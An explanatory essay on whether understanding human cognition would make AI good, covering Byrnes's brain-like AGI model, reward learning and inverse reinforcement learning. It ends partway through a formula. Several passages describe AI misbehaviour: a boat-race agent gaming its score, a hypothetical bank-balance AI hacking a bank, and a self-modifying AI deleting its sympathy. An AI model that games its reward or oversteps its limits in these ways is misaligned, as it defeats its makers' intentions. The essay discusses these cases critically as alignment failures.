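# Would understanding human cognition guarantee that AI is good?

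## The argument from understanding to goodness, and its premises

Some people believe that progress in the study of human cognition will solve alignment, the task of making an AI pursue what its makers, or people in general, want it to pursue, with little or no extra work. On this view, once researchers understand human cognition, the AI they build from that understanding will be good. A related view holds that an AI that itself understands people will be good to them.

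The definition of AGI is rough. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, complain that researchers often define human intelligence as whatever most humans have. The usual formal definition of general intelligence (the ability to compute anything computable, within the limits of one's resources) is no better, because a laptop would count as an AGI. A rough definition is enough for both arguments, because they concern machines with roughly a person's breadth of ability.

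Alignment has two parts. A column for the Association for Psychological Science describes the obvious approach as training a computer to recognise and understand human goals, and making sure that it helps people reach them. The first part concerns what the machine knows, and the second concerns its values, meaning what it pursues for its own sake. Both arguments move from knowledge to values, and most of the dispute is about that step.

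### Who does the understanding

The claim that understanding human cognition makes AI good does not specify whose understanding it means. It could mean what the AI's builders know about how human minds work, or what the AI itself knows about human minds, including what people value.

Researchers' understanding of human cognition and an AI's understanding of people can each exist without the other. A psychologist who knows a good deal about human memory could write a program that reproduces the mistakes people make when they memorise lists of words, but the program would have no notion of what a person is. Conversely, engineers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, using an architecture that, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, "owes little to the brain". The engineers did not first have to know whatever these models pick up about people.

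The two readings are easy to confuse, partly because the same facts about human sympathy seem to support both. But they fail at different steps, so each needs its own premises.

### The builders' argument

Written out in full, the argument from the builders' understanding has five premises:

- B1. Builders learn how people think.
- B2. They build the AI to work that way.
- B3. What thinks as people do wants what people want.
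- B4. What people want is good enough.
- B5. The AI stays good when it is more powerful than a person, when it runs in many copies, or when its circumstances are unlike any person's.

B1 is a prediction about science and B2 is one about engineering. B3 infers a mind's aims from how it works, a step that the first two premises don't support. B4 is a contestable moral judgement about people. An essay published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with risks from technology, remarks that it is sometimes considered newsworthy when a powerful human acts justly without compulsion, and asks whether AIs would not weigh the likely rewards and penalties of betrayal much as people do. B5 covers everything that happens after the AI is built. An AI could start with a decent person's values and lose them, or keep them and still do harm in a position no decent person has ever held.

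The argument needs all five premises to be true. Suppose someone gives each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. This is how much confidence the argument alone can give that person that AI will be good. Their overall confidence could be higher, since AI might turn out well for some unrelated reason.

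### Three routes to AGI

How much the builders have to know depends on what they are building. There are three routes, and researchers disagree about which is safest.

Engineers might design an AGI from scratch, using whatever methods work, with no attempt to follow the brain. Today's language models fit this description in their architecture, though their training material is human. An older and simpler case is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. In a game the year before, an early version sacrificed a pawn, a move Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the episode to distinguish a machine's performance from the process behind it. Deep Blue found its moves by brute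 search with a fairly crude way of judging positions, and it had no passion for chess. Human-looking output is therefore poor evidence for B2, which has to be about how the machine works inside.

A second route is brain-like AI, which uses principles from the brain without copying a particular person. The builders' argument fits this route best. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose work the Asterisk essay presents, expects AI developers to converge on a design that combines a learning system with a largely fixed system that determines what it learns to want. Many AI researchers expect language models to become as capable without this design. The essay acknowledges that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

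The third route is whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular person's brain that is detailed enough to behave as that person would. Here B2 could come true without B1, because a sufficiently exact copy works as the original does whether or not anyone can explain it. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting from a conference on future AI, describes an exchange about this between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers. Kurzweil said that nobody proposed to emulate the brain and stop there, and that the engineering would lead to an understanding of intelligence. The reporter was unconvinced, arguing that copying something at a very low level need not make its higher-level structure clearer and that Kurzweil's camp had not explained how it would.

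### Who has held the first two premises

B1 and B2 are as old as AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, spent decades building programs that were also theories of human thought. Newell began using computer simulation as the key tool for modelling the mind in the autumn of 1955, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997). In the method that Newell and his co-workers described (1958), the researcher writes each elementary step of a theory of problem solving as a small computer routine and assembles the routines into a program. Running the program shows exactly what behaviour the theory predicts, which the researcher can compare with what people do in the laboratory.

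Psychology also contributed to AI. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) recalled that many of the basic mechanisms of their General Problem Solver came from close analysis of transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving problems. They in turn used the program to test their psychological theories.

Neither man claimed in that lecture that such a machine would be good, and their definitions leave the question open. They measured a system's intelligence "by its ability to achieve stated ends". In their account, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes. The theory explains how a thinker gets from the test to the answer, but not where the test comes from or why a thinker should care about passing one test rather than another. Complete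 success on these terms would establish B1 and B2 for problem solving but give no further support to B3.

The ambition lasted longer than the founders' programs. According to Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind* argues that engineers can reverse-engineer the brain to create a computer mind that works like a human one. An online essay, *The Dark Side of Cognition Hypothesis*, calls a sufficient understanding of the mind a precondition for building mind-like systems, and proposes that this could unify AI engineering and AI safety. The argument is attractive because, if the same knowledge provides both capability and good behaviour, nobody has to solve alignment separately.

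Dietrich and colleagues object to one strand of this tradition, the hope of learning how people think by first building something that thinks. They argue that this gets the flow of information backwards, since nobody can replicate an extraordinarily complex system without knowing how it works. They blame AI's origins in the heyday of behaviourism, the school of psychology for which only a specification of the desired behaviour mattered. Their diagnosis is useful even to someone who doubts that such replication is impossible. Researchers conflated matching what people do with knowing why they do it, and human intelligence with the rest of human psychology, including motives. B3 gets much of its plausibility from the second conflation.

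### From a human nature to a human ethics

One abstract, *Robot Ethics* by Blake, Stahl and Fairweather (2007 or later), does extend the argument to ethics. It starts from a proposal by the Singularity Institute, the research group around Yudkowsky. The Institute wanted to begin with a "seed AI", a program that might lack human intelligence but could improve itself step by step. It saw little reason to expect such a program to share human values, which come largely from human evolution, so it proposed making the AI "friendly" by building in goals such as sympathy towards humanity.

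Blake and colleagues agree about the problem but reject the proposed solution. They argue that an AI that can change its own programming might pursue some of its goals by altering others. If its nature is alien, an added instruction to feel sympathy will conflict with much of its other programming, and the first goals it alters will probably be those that do not fit its nature. In their view, a being's values come from its nature, so engineers who want a robot to behave well towards people should give it a nature like a person's, and then "an ethics like ours would follow from its nature". This is B3 almost word for word. The abstract adds that a robot that is to respect and protect humans should be a social being whom people treat as an equal.

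Blake and colleagues write that such an agent "should have no more trouble being good than we do", but they explicitly concede that this is no guarantee. People have plenty of trouble being good. The text that comes closest to asserting the whole argument therefore does not include the guarantee.

Another difficulty is that "nature" might mean the way a mind reasons, or it might mean its drives, its upbringing and its dependence on others. The remark about social beings suggests the wider sense, in which case the builders would need more than a theory of human thinking. A further difficulty is that the objection to the seed AI also applies to a humanlike one. Human goals conflict. The psychologists' column mentions *akrasia*, the philosophers' word for cases such as wanting to write but scrolling on a phone instead. A humanlike machine with access to its own programming could resolve a conflict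 between sympathy and ambition by deleting the sympathy. Blake and colleagues would need to show that sympathy is more fundamental to human nature than the goals it conflicts with, but the abstract contains no argument for this.

More recent writers who make this argument claim less. The Asterisk essay holds that studying the brain "might be able to help" designers give a brain-like AGI prosocial motives instead of selfish ones, for instance by working out how innate drives produce prosocial motives in humans. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, suggests that research on how the brain handles social norms and other people's minds could produce AI better aligned with human values. It also warns against the naive belief that everything about humans is safe, which casts doubt on B4.

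### The machine's argument

The second reading needs only two premises:

- M1. A capable AI will understand what people value.
- M2. Whoever understands values is moved by them.

M1 is surprisingly widely accepted. Even the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's very pessimistic book rejects the idea that a machine would wipe out humanity without realising that people would have objected. An AI that is good enough at predicting the world will know what its operators meant. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies warns that the AI will know this and not care. The argument therefore depends mainly on M2, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

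Popular versions of M2 tend to generalise from people. In *The need for Friendly AI* (2009), a blogger discusses a correspondent's observation that more intelligent people are normally more "good", in that they tend to work on things that benefit the human race. The blogger replies that everyone has known people who are clever without being wise. Even if the observation were accurate, it would not easily carry over to AI, since it concerns only humans, who share much else besides intelligence. The Foresight Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?* (2009) makes the weaker claim that a machine that can understand anything at all, in the full human sense, is the "necessary first step" towards beneficial AI, which leaves open the possibility that later steps go wrong.

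On 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies should aim for an AI that is robustly aligned to care about sentient life. He said there was a case that this would be easier to build than an AI that cares about human life alone, because the AI itself would be sentient. As support, he pointed to human empathy for animals and to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. He thinks this care is "an emergent property" of people modeling others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, because that is the most efficient way to do it.

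Sutskever's version differs from the bare claim that knowledge motivates the knower, because the care comes from acquiring the knowledge in a particular way, by using one's own mind to simulate others. His argument therefore depends partly on how the AI works inside, which brings it close to B2 and B3. It also assumes that this shortcut would be efficient for a machine, but the shortcut works best between similar minds. If Anyone Builds It illustrates how it can fail with pulp magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women, because the illustrators assumed aliens shared their tastes. A machine very unlike a person might predict people better by another method that involves no fellow feeling.

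Sutskever hedged, saying of care for sentient life that "this also needs to be achieved" and describing the ability to learn human values and the ability to optimise them as separate and fragile. *We are nowhere near AGI. That's bad*, a blog post about the interview, omits these hedges and comes closer to M2 than anything he said. It interprets him as making a scientific prediction that AI *will* care about sentient beings, because true intelligence may require empathy.

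### "Understanding", "good" and "guarantee"

Both arguments change a great deal with the meaning of three words.

Understanding a mind can mean being able to predict its behaviour, as a good card player does without a theory of the brain. It can mean knowing the algorithm, the steps by which the mind gets from what it perceives to what it does, which Newell and Simon sought. Or it can mean being able to rebuild the mind, which builders might do by emulation without knowing the algorithm. As Dietrich and colleagues put it, "Emulation is not explanation." The builders' argument requires at least one of the last two kinds of understanding, and that understanding must cover motives as well as reasoning. Motives may be harder to understand. Sutskever finds it easy to imagine how evolution made people want food that smells good, since smell is a chemical signal. But he called it a mystery how evolution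 made people care about their standing in society, which the brain has to work out from many scattered cues, and he knew of no good hypothesis.

A "good" AI can mean at least three things. A harmless AI does not injure people, an obedient one does what its operators tell it, and a benevolent one wants people to do well and acts on that. None of these includes the others. For example, an obedient AI is dangerous if its owner is malicious, and a benevolent one may refuse orders. Blake and colleagues ask for a robot that respects and protects people as their equal, which is not really obedience. Dietrich and colleagues object on moral grounds to the usual talk of aligning AI with human values because it makes AIs subservient. Sutskever proposes a benevolent AI that cares for sentient life. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, and Sutskever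 agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

A strict guarantee means that the AI is good in every case. The weaker claim is that understanding makes a good AI more likely. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that a strict guarantee is the wrong goal for any general intelligence, in part because an agent's initial values could change as it learns from a complex environment. Yet the difference between "certain" and "very likely" matters more here than in most engineering. When a correspondent saw only a "thin possibility" of unfriendly machines, the 2009 blogger replied that a thin possibility is worth worrying about when the whole human race might be lost. Copying adds to the problem. If each copy of a system had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong, the chance that ten thousand copies all behaved would be about 1 in 22,000.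 Real copies are not independent because they share flaws, so they might well all behave, or all fail together.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to run a ward at night. The strong claim is that because the engineers know how a good nurse's mind works, the AI is certain to care about the patients. If the engineers can only predict what nurses do, the AI may match the nurses on ordinary nights for different reasons, then act differently on the first night unlike any in the records. If the AI only does as the staff say, it will also help a doctor hide a dosing error. If the AI is only more likely to care about the patients, the hospital can test the claim by comparing wards, but it must also ask how much more likely, and how bad the remaining nights could be. With all three parts weakened, the claim is that engineers who can predict nurses have a better chance of building an AI that follows instructions.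 Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it would not justify putting the AI in charge of the ward.

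## How a mind learns and what it aims at

B3, the premise that anything that thinks as people do wants what people want, is true only if the way something thinks determines what it wants. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, routinely build systems for which this is false. They write a learning algorithm, which turns experience into skill, and a separate reward function, which scores what happens. They can change either one without changing the other.

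### Learning from reward

A simple reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each available action brings. It tries an action, the reward function returns a number, and the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards that number:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, or how far the reward was from what the learner expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines what fraction of the error the learner corrects after each try. Over time the learner comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. Animals seem to do something similar. According to Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel prediction errors.

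Suppose an agent can either keep something or share it. Keeping it gives the agent 0.5. Sharing it takes 0.2 from the agent and gives another person 1. The learning rate is 0.5, the agent's estimates of the two actions' values start at 0, and it tries each action three times.

| Action | What the reward function counts | Reward | Estimate after 1 try | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
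| Keep | Either version | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Share | Only the agent's own payoff | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.175 |
| Share | The other person's payoff as well, in full | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With the same learning rule, an agent learns to keep if only its own payoff counts and to share if the other person's payoff counts fully.

The reward function can also give the other person's payoff an intermediate weight, *w*. The reward for sharing is then *w* − 0.2, which exceeds 0.5 only when *w* is above 0.7. An agent with a weight of 0.6 gives the other person a good deal of consideration but still keeps everything. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because after equal numbers of tries it scales both estimates by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Someone who knew the learning rule perfectly but didn't know *w* could not predict what the agent would end up doing.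 Giving the agent more knowledge about the other person wouldn't help either, since both versions could contain an accurate record that sharing gives someone else 1.

More sophisticated learners, which build a model of the world and use it to plan, also acquire goals that are not in their reward function. Byrnes's example is wanting to get out of debt. Nobody is born with a drive about debt, so this goal must come from innate drives combined with what a person has learned about money. But a learner cannot develop goals without any reward. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes considers MuZero, a program that learns to play games, with a reward function that always returns zero. He writes that it would produce random outputs forever and "won't start fighting for justice".

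### Two subsystems in the brain

Byrnes argues that the human brain has the same division. He describes the anatomy in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and *Two subsystems*, two posts from an online series he revised in January 2026. The part he calls the Learning Subsystem is mainly the cortex, along with the striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones and improve only with experience. Its learning rules and large-scale wiring are innate, though, so it isn't a blank slate.

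The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch. It contains innate drives and reflexes, such as the sequence of muscle contractions in vomiting, and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, human and squirrel cortexes learn different skills largely because they receive different rewards. Byrnes suggests, as a simplification, that the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

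The theory explains why mammals have two visual systems. A mouse runs away from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Genes could not attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories from experience, and which neurons will represent birds is not fixed in advance. The brainstem therefore needs its own, cruder visual system, and mice apparently have a bird detector there that connects directly to a circuit for running away.

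The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. If the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must produce whatever useful things newborns do. Byrnes cites a 2023 article in which the psychologists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. But he warns that this kind of evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. He also points to the 50 billion granule cells of the adult cerebellum, whose local connections look random. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify all those connections, and a circuit with random inputs can't do anything useful until it has learned what the inputs mean.

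Counts of neuron types provide further evidence. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent cell atlases of the mouse brain and reports that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same cell types with modest variations, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great many distinct types. This is roughly what one would expect if the brain had a few general learning circuits alongside hundreds of special-purpose ones. The review also describes experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups in the steering regions of rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea and the experience of social isolation. In human patients, stimulating the midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity.

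The review has not passed peer review, and Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and for help with the writing. Their cell counts are still evidence for his theory, but their interpretation of the counts is not independent support. The stimulation experiments show that these regions can trigger social emotions, which is a weaker claim than Byrnes's view that all motivations ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem, "no exceptions".

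Other researchers reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who believe that evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. Others compare the cortex to an AI model that evolution has trained before birth. Byrnes calls his summary of these camps a caricature. He is unsure how far his view is from the mainstream, because he thinks most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

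B3 would gain some support if evolution built motives into the cortex itself, because builders who copied the cortex closely would then copy some human motives too. If Byrnes is right, they would copy none. But even the modular view wouldn't make human motives a necessary part of intelligence, since builders who understood a module for sympathy could still leave it out. The keep-or-share example doesn't depend on anatomy either, because it needs only a learner and a reward function that someone can change separately.

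### What builders would still have to choose

Even if researchers completely understood the Learning Subsystem, they would still need to give it a reward function. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients of that function by whether intelligence requires them and whether humans have them.

Some drives may be necessary for general intelligence. Byrnes's main candidate is curiosity, at least early in training, before the system has learned that seeking information is useful. A system with only curiosity could spend eternity finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, so it may also need a drive to pay attention to people and language. Other human drives, such as hunger, disgust and the social instincts, seem optional. Byrnes notes that high-functioning sociopaths can master science, make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about honour and justice without being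 moved by either. Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

He therefore thinks that an AI could be brain-like, in the sense of resembling part of the brain, and still have motives nothing like a person's. In *What's the problem*, the first post of the series, he compares AI development with the history of flight. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds closely but did not copy the flapping. He expects AI developers to leave out whatever they can too, such as the sense of smell, which some highly intelligent people are born without.

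Byrnes also makes a stronger claim, that developers who follow the easiest path *will* build AIs with alien motives. He argues that social drives are unnecessary for capability and nobody knows how the brain implements them, whereas a bank-balance drive is easy to program. This is a forecast about people's incentives, and not everyone shares it. A contributor to a 2015 collection of essays on the website Edge argued that developers have solid economic incentives to align machines with human values as the machines move into the human environment. A household robot that frightens its owners, for example, would not sell. But a bad drive may look fine at first. Byrnes predicts that the bank-balance AI would work well until it became competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Commercial pressure would encourage developers to fix faults that customers can see, but it might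 not help with one that appears only in more capable systems.

Jeff Hawkins, a researcher who is trying to reverse-engineer the cortex, has a similar picture of the brain but is much less worried. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which he admits may be a bit mean, Hawkins thinks the cortex alone has no goals, like a map lying on a table, and troublesome drives such as greed come from older parts of the brain that he isn't trying to copy. Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build only a cortex, because a system with no motives would do nothing useful. Once developers attach a reward function, they can't infer much about the safety of the combination from the safety of the cortex alone.

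### How people came to have their values

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the possibility that any intelligent being would end up with roughly human values, whatever reward function it started with. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, they trace human kindness to particular circumstances in primate history that a machine would not share.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Sutskever, explain empathy by a shortcut in which people use their own minds to model others. Early humans needed to predict one another to tell friends from enemies, and the shortcut evolved easily because their brains were alike. But imagining another person's experience was never fully separate from people's own feelings, which is why they wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "glorious accident", and an AI in training doesn't start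 with a humanlike brain in which it could happen again.

Other intelligent species might have solved the same problem differently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might calculate that one individual shares 50 per cent of their ancestry and another 12.5 per cent, and form alliances on that basis without developing a general feeling of friendship. Humans are kind for real reasons, but many of those reasons concern what was easy to evolve. Human arms contain blood for the same kind of reason, and a robot arm does similar work without it.

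Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the Christian belief in human equality before God played a part in ending slavery in most of the world, and they are not confident that people would have reached universal moral ideas without some such belief. They also doubt that one could simply raise an AI like a child, because an upbringing works by interacting with a particular kind of brain, and a different kind of mind would react differently to the same lessons.

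They acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, calling the story about empathy a guess and saying that the truth is probably more complicated. They don't show that kindness is rare among possible minds, and nobody has a sample of alien species from which to estimate how common it is. They advise readers who suspect that evolution generally tends to produce kind creatures to talk to a quietly competent evolutionary biologist, which may be good advice but doesn't support their claim. Some evidence suggests that social motives are older than primates. Byrnes mentions cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability. But rodents and humans inherited much of their brains from a common ancestor, so finding similar circuits in both doesn't show that kindness would arise independently in a machine.

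The two accounts also differ on where sympathy comes from, and this is unresolved. If it comes from a dedicated drive in the Steering Subsystem, builders have to add it. If it is partly a side effect of how humans predict one another, a sufficiently close copy of human thinking might include it without anyone adding it. The second possibility is better for B3, but the copy would have to include the overlap between imagining a feeling and having it. An engineer who was only trying to predict people accurately might well regard that overlap as a defect and remove it.

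### Whether choosing the values makes AI safe

S. Abbas Raza, founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, accepts that understanding the brain leaves the choice of values to the builders, and he finds this reassuring. In the same Edge collection, Raza (2015), *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, considers two ways to create an AI. Engineers could write programs for many separate abilities and combine them, in which case they would simply program in the values they wanted. Or they could decipher the human brain and reproduce its structure.

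Raza doubts that engineers using the second method could also give an AI human values by copying the brain's emotional centres. Human brains respond to information from human bodies, and an AI would need very different things to survive. He argues that an AI could develop desires of its own only through a long process of reproduction, variation and natural selection, which it won't go through. So "we'll end up giving it whatever values we choose for it". He concludes that an AI would have no independent purposes that might threaten humanity. Even robot soldiers would only carry out their creators' intentions.

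Raza and Byrnes largely agree on the facts about brains. Safety doesn't follow from those facts, because an AI's makers choose a reward function or some other set of instructions, which may not give it the values they intended. Raza considers whether an AI's goals would come from its makers or from the AI itself, but a goal can come entirely from the makers and still not be what they meant. The bank-balance AI has no desires of its own in Raza's sense. It hacks the bank because it pursues exactly what its programmers told it to pursue.

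Yudkowsky (2015) makes this reply in *The Value Loading Problem*, from the same collection: "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". He imagines an AI that learns from examples of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and its developers conclude that their method works. When it becomes much more capable, it fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The scenario is deliberately extreme, but milder versions have happened. Chen and Macosko describe an AI that was supposed to learn to win a boat race. Its reward was the game's score, and it learned that it could score more by driving in circles and collecting power-ups than by finishing the race.

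A better score would fix the boat, but a reward for acting ethically is much harder to write down. The programmers cannot point to the concept of ethics inside the AI because, as Byrnes explains in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a system that learns from scratch stores its concepts in huge unlabelled data structures. Early in training, it may not have a concept of ethics at all. The programmers must instead reward something they can measure, such as human approval, and hope the AI comes to care about what they had in mind. The Edge contributor who was more hopeful about economic incentives thought that learning human values need not be harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Even if that is true, the programmers would still have to get the AI to act on what it had learned.

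Even with a correct reward function, an agent may not learn the right behavior. Consider the version of the keep-or-share agent whose reward counts the other person's payoff in full, so that sharing earns the higher reward. Suppose the agent always chooses the action with the higher estimated reward and breaks the initial tie at random. If it shares first, its estimate for sharing rises to 0.4 and it shares every time after that. If it keeps first, its estimate for keeping rises to 0.25 while its estimate for sharing remains at 0, so it never shares. Engineers can avoid this by making the agent try each action occasionally. But no agent can try everything in a complicated world, so what it learns to pursue will depend partly on what it happens to experience.

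The world can also change after the learning is over. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. The two cues used to coincide, but they no longer do as the climate warms, and the caribou still migrate by day length. A reward function that matched its makers' intentions during training could likewise stop matching them when conditions change.

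Byrnes accepts that today's language models can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way. A coding assistant asked to remove a program's memory leaks, for example, won't usually delete all the code, so people who use chatbots may feel that this problem is largely solved. Byrnes thinks the models behave this way because they acquire most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and he argues that we can learn little from them about a brain-like AI that learns mainly from reward. If he is wrong about how developers will reach AGI, the gap between the chosen reward and the intended values may be easier to manage than he fears.

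Raza also suggests that engineers could easily stop an AI from changing its most basic imperatives. Even if that is easy, it helps only if the imperatives are right. If the makers found a mistake after the AI was running, they would want those imperatives to change.

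## Whether values can be read off from how people think and choose

If the makers of an AI have to choose its values, they might still learn what to choose from a complete science of human thought. The science would describe what people want as well as how they reason, and the makers could write those wants into the machine. This reply abandons B3, because it doesn't rely on humanlike values coming with humanlike thinking. It relies instead on the premise that anyone who knows enough about how people think and behave can work out what they value.

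### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse and estimates an agent's reward function from its recorded behaviour. The algorithm starts with an estimate, computes how an agent with that reward function would behave, compares the result with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the estimate. For example, if real drivers use motorways more than the simulated ones do, it raises the reward for motorways.

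Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it alongside a very similar method from economics. It is useful because engineers often can't write down a reward function for a task such as scrambling an egg, but they can record someone doing it. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

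Russell has also proposed the idea as a basis for safe AI. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises his principles: the machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and it should learn about them from people's choices.

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction because that road leads home. An algorithm could infer that the driver likes being at home or likes turning left, and both inferences predict the same behaviour until the road is rerouted. Rawat and Rust note that a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action always fits the behaviour perfectly, but usually isn't the true reward.

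Observing the agent under different conditions helps identify its reward. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. They also describe an experiment in which two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" were disabled. An ant trained by a method that mixed up the reward with the original conditions then failed completely. The ant learned to crawl when it was given a reward that a different method had separated from those conditions. But this kind of evidence identifies the reward only if the observer already knows how the agent turns its wants into actions, and researchers usually assume that it does so more or less rationally.

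### Planners and rewards

People make mistakes, and many of their mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about such a person. They describe the person as a pair. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants. The planner *p* turns *R* into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The result is a policy *π*, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

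p(R) = π

The observer sees only *π* and has to recover both *p* and *R*. For example, a woman who pays for a gym membership and never goes may value fitness but be bad at following through, or she may enjoy owning a gym card and already have what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows *π* perfectly and has nothing left to learn from watching. They prove that even then, every possible reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because for any *R* we can choose a planner that ignores *R* and always outputs *π*. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any account of what the person wants.

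This matters for a machine that tries to help. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, at least one reward function that fits everything it has seen would make its regret at least half of the maximum possible.

Three extreme pairs are especially important in the rest of the argument.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the gym member |
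|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants to pay and stay away, and she succeeds |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything but this, and she always fails |
| Indifferent: produces her behaviour whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and her behaviour is like a reflex |

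All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, including in situations she hasn't met yet. No further observation could count against any of them.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One might hope that this habit, known as Occam's razor, would eliminate the silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument goes as follows:

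1. Anyone who has a pair that fits the behaviour can run the planner on the reward function and obtain *π*. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for *π*.
2. Anyone who has a program for *π* can build each extreme pair with a few extra lines. For example, the reward function in the rational pair runs the program for *π* and returns 1 if the action matches.
3. The extreme pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits.

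In symbols, if *K* is the length of the shortest program and *c* is a small constant:

K(extreme pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

An observer could reject the three extreme pairs by hand, but would still have to tell the true pair, (*p*, *R*), from its negated version, (−*p*, −*R*). Both produce the same behaviour, because the planner −*p* is defined as doing with any reward what *p* would do with the negative of that reward. The negated version's program is hardly any longer, so the observer can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

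Whether a constant counts as small depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negating a function, be short. They don't precisely define a reasonable language, although ordinary ones seem to qualify.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would need to separate what they really wanted to pay for each item from the distortion. People also disagree about what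 is irrational. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the true pair is only about as simple as the extreme pairs, so Occam's razor still doesn't pick it out.

### One choice with three explanations

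Most researchers assume something weaker than perfect rationality: people tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. With two options, say tea and coffee, a common rule for the probability of choosing tea is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

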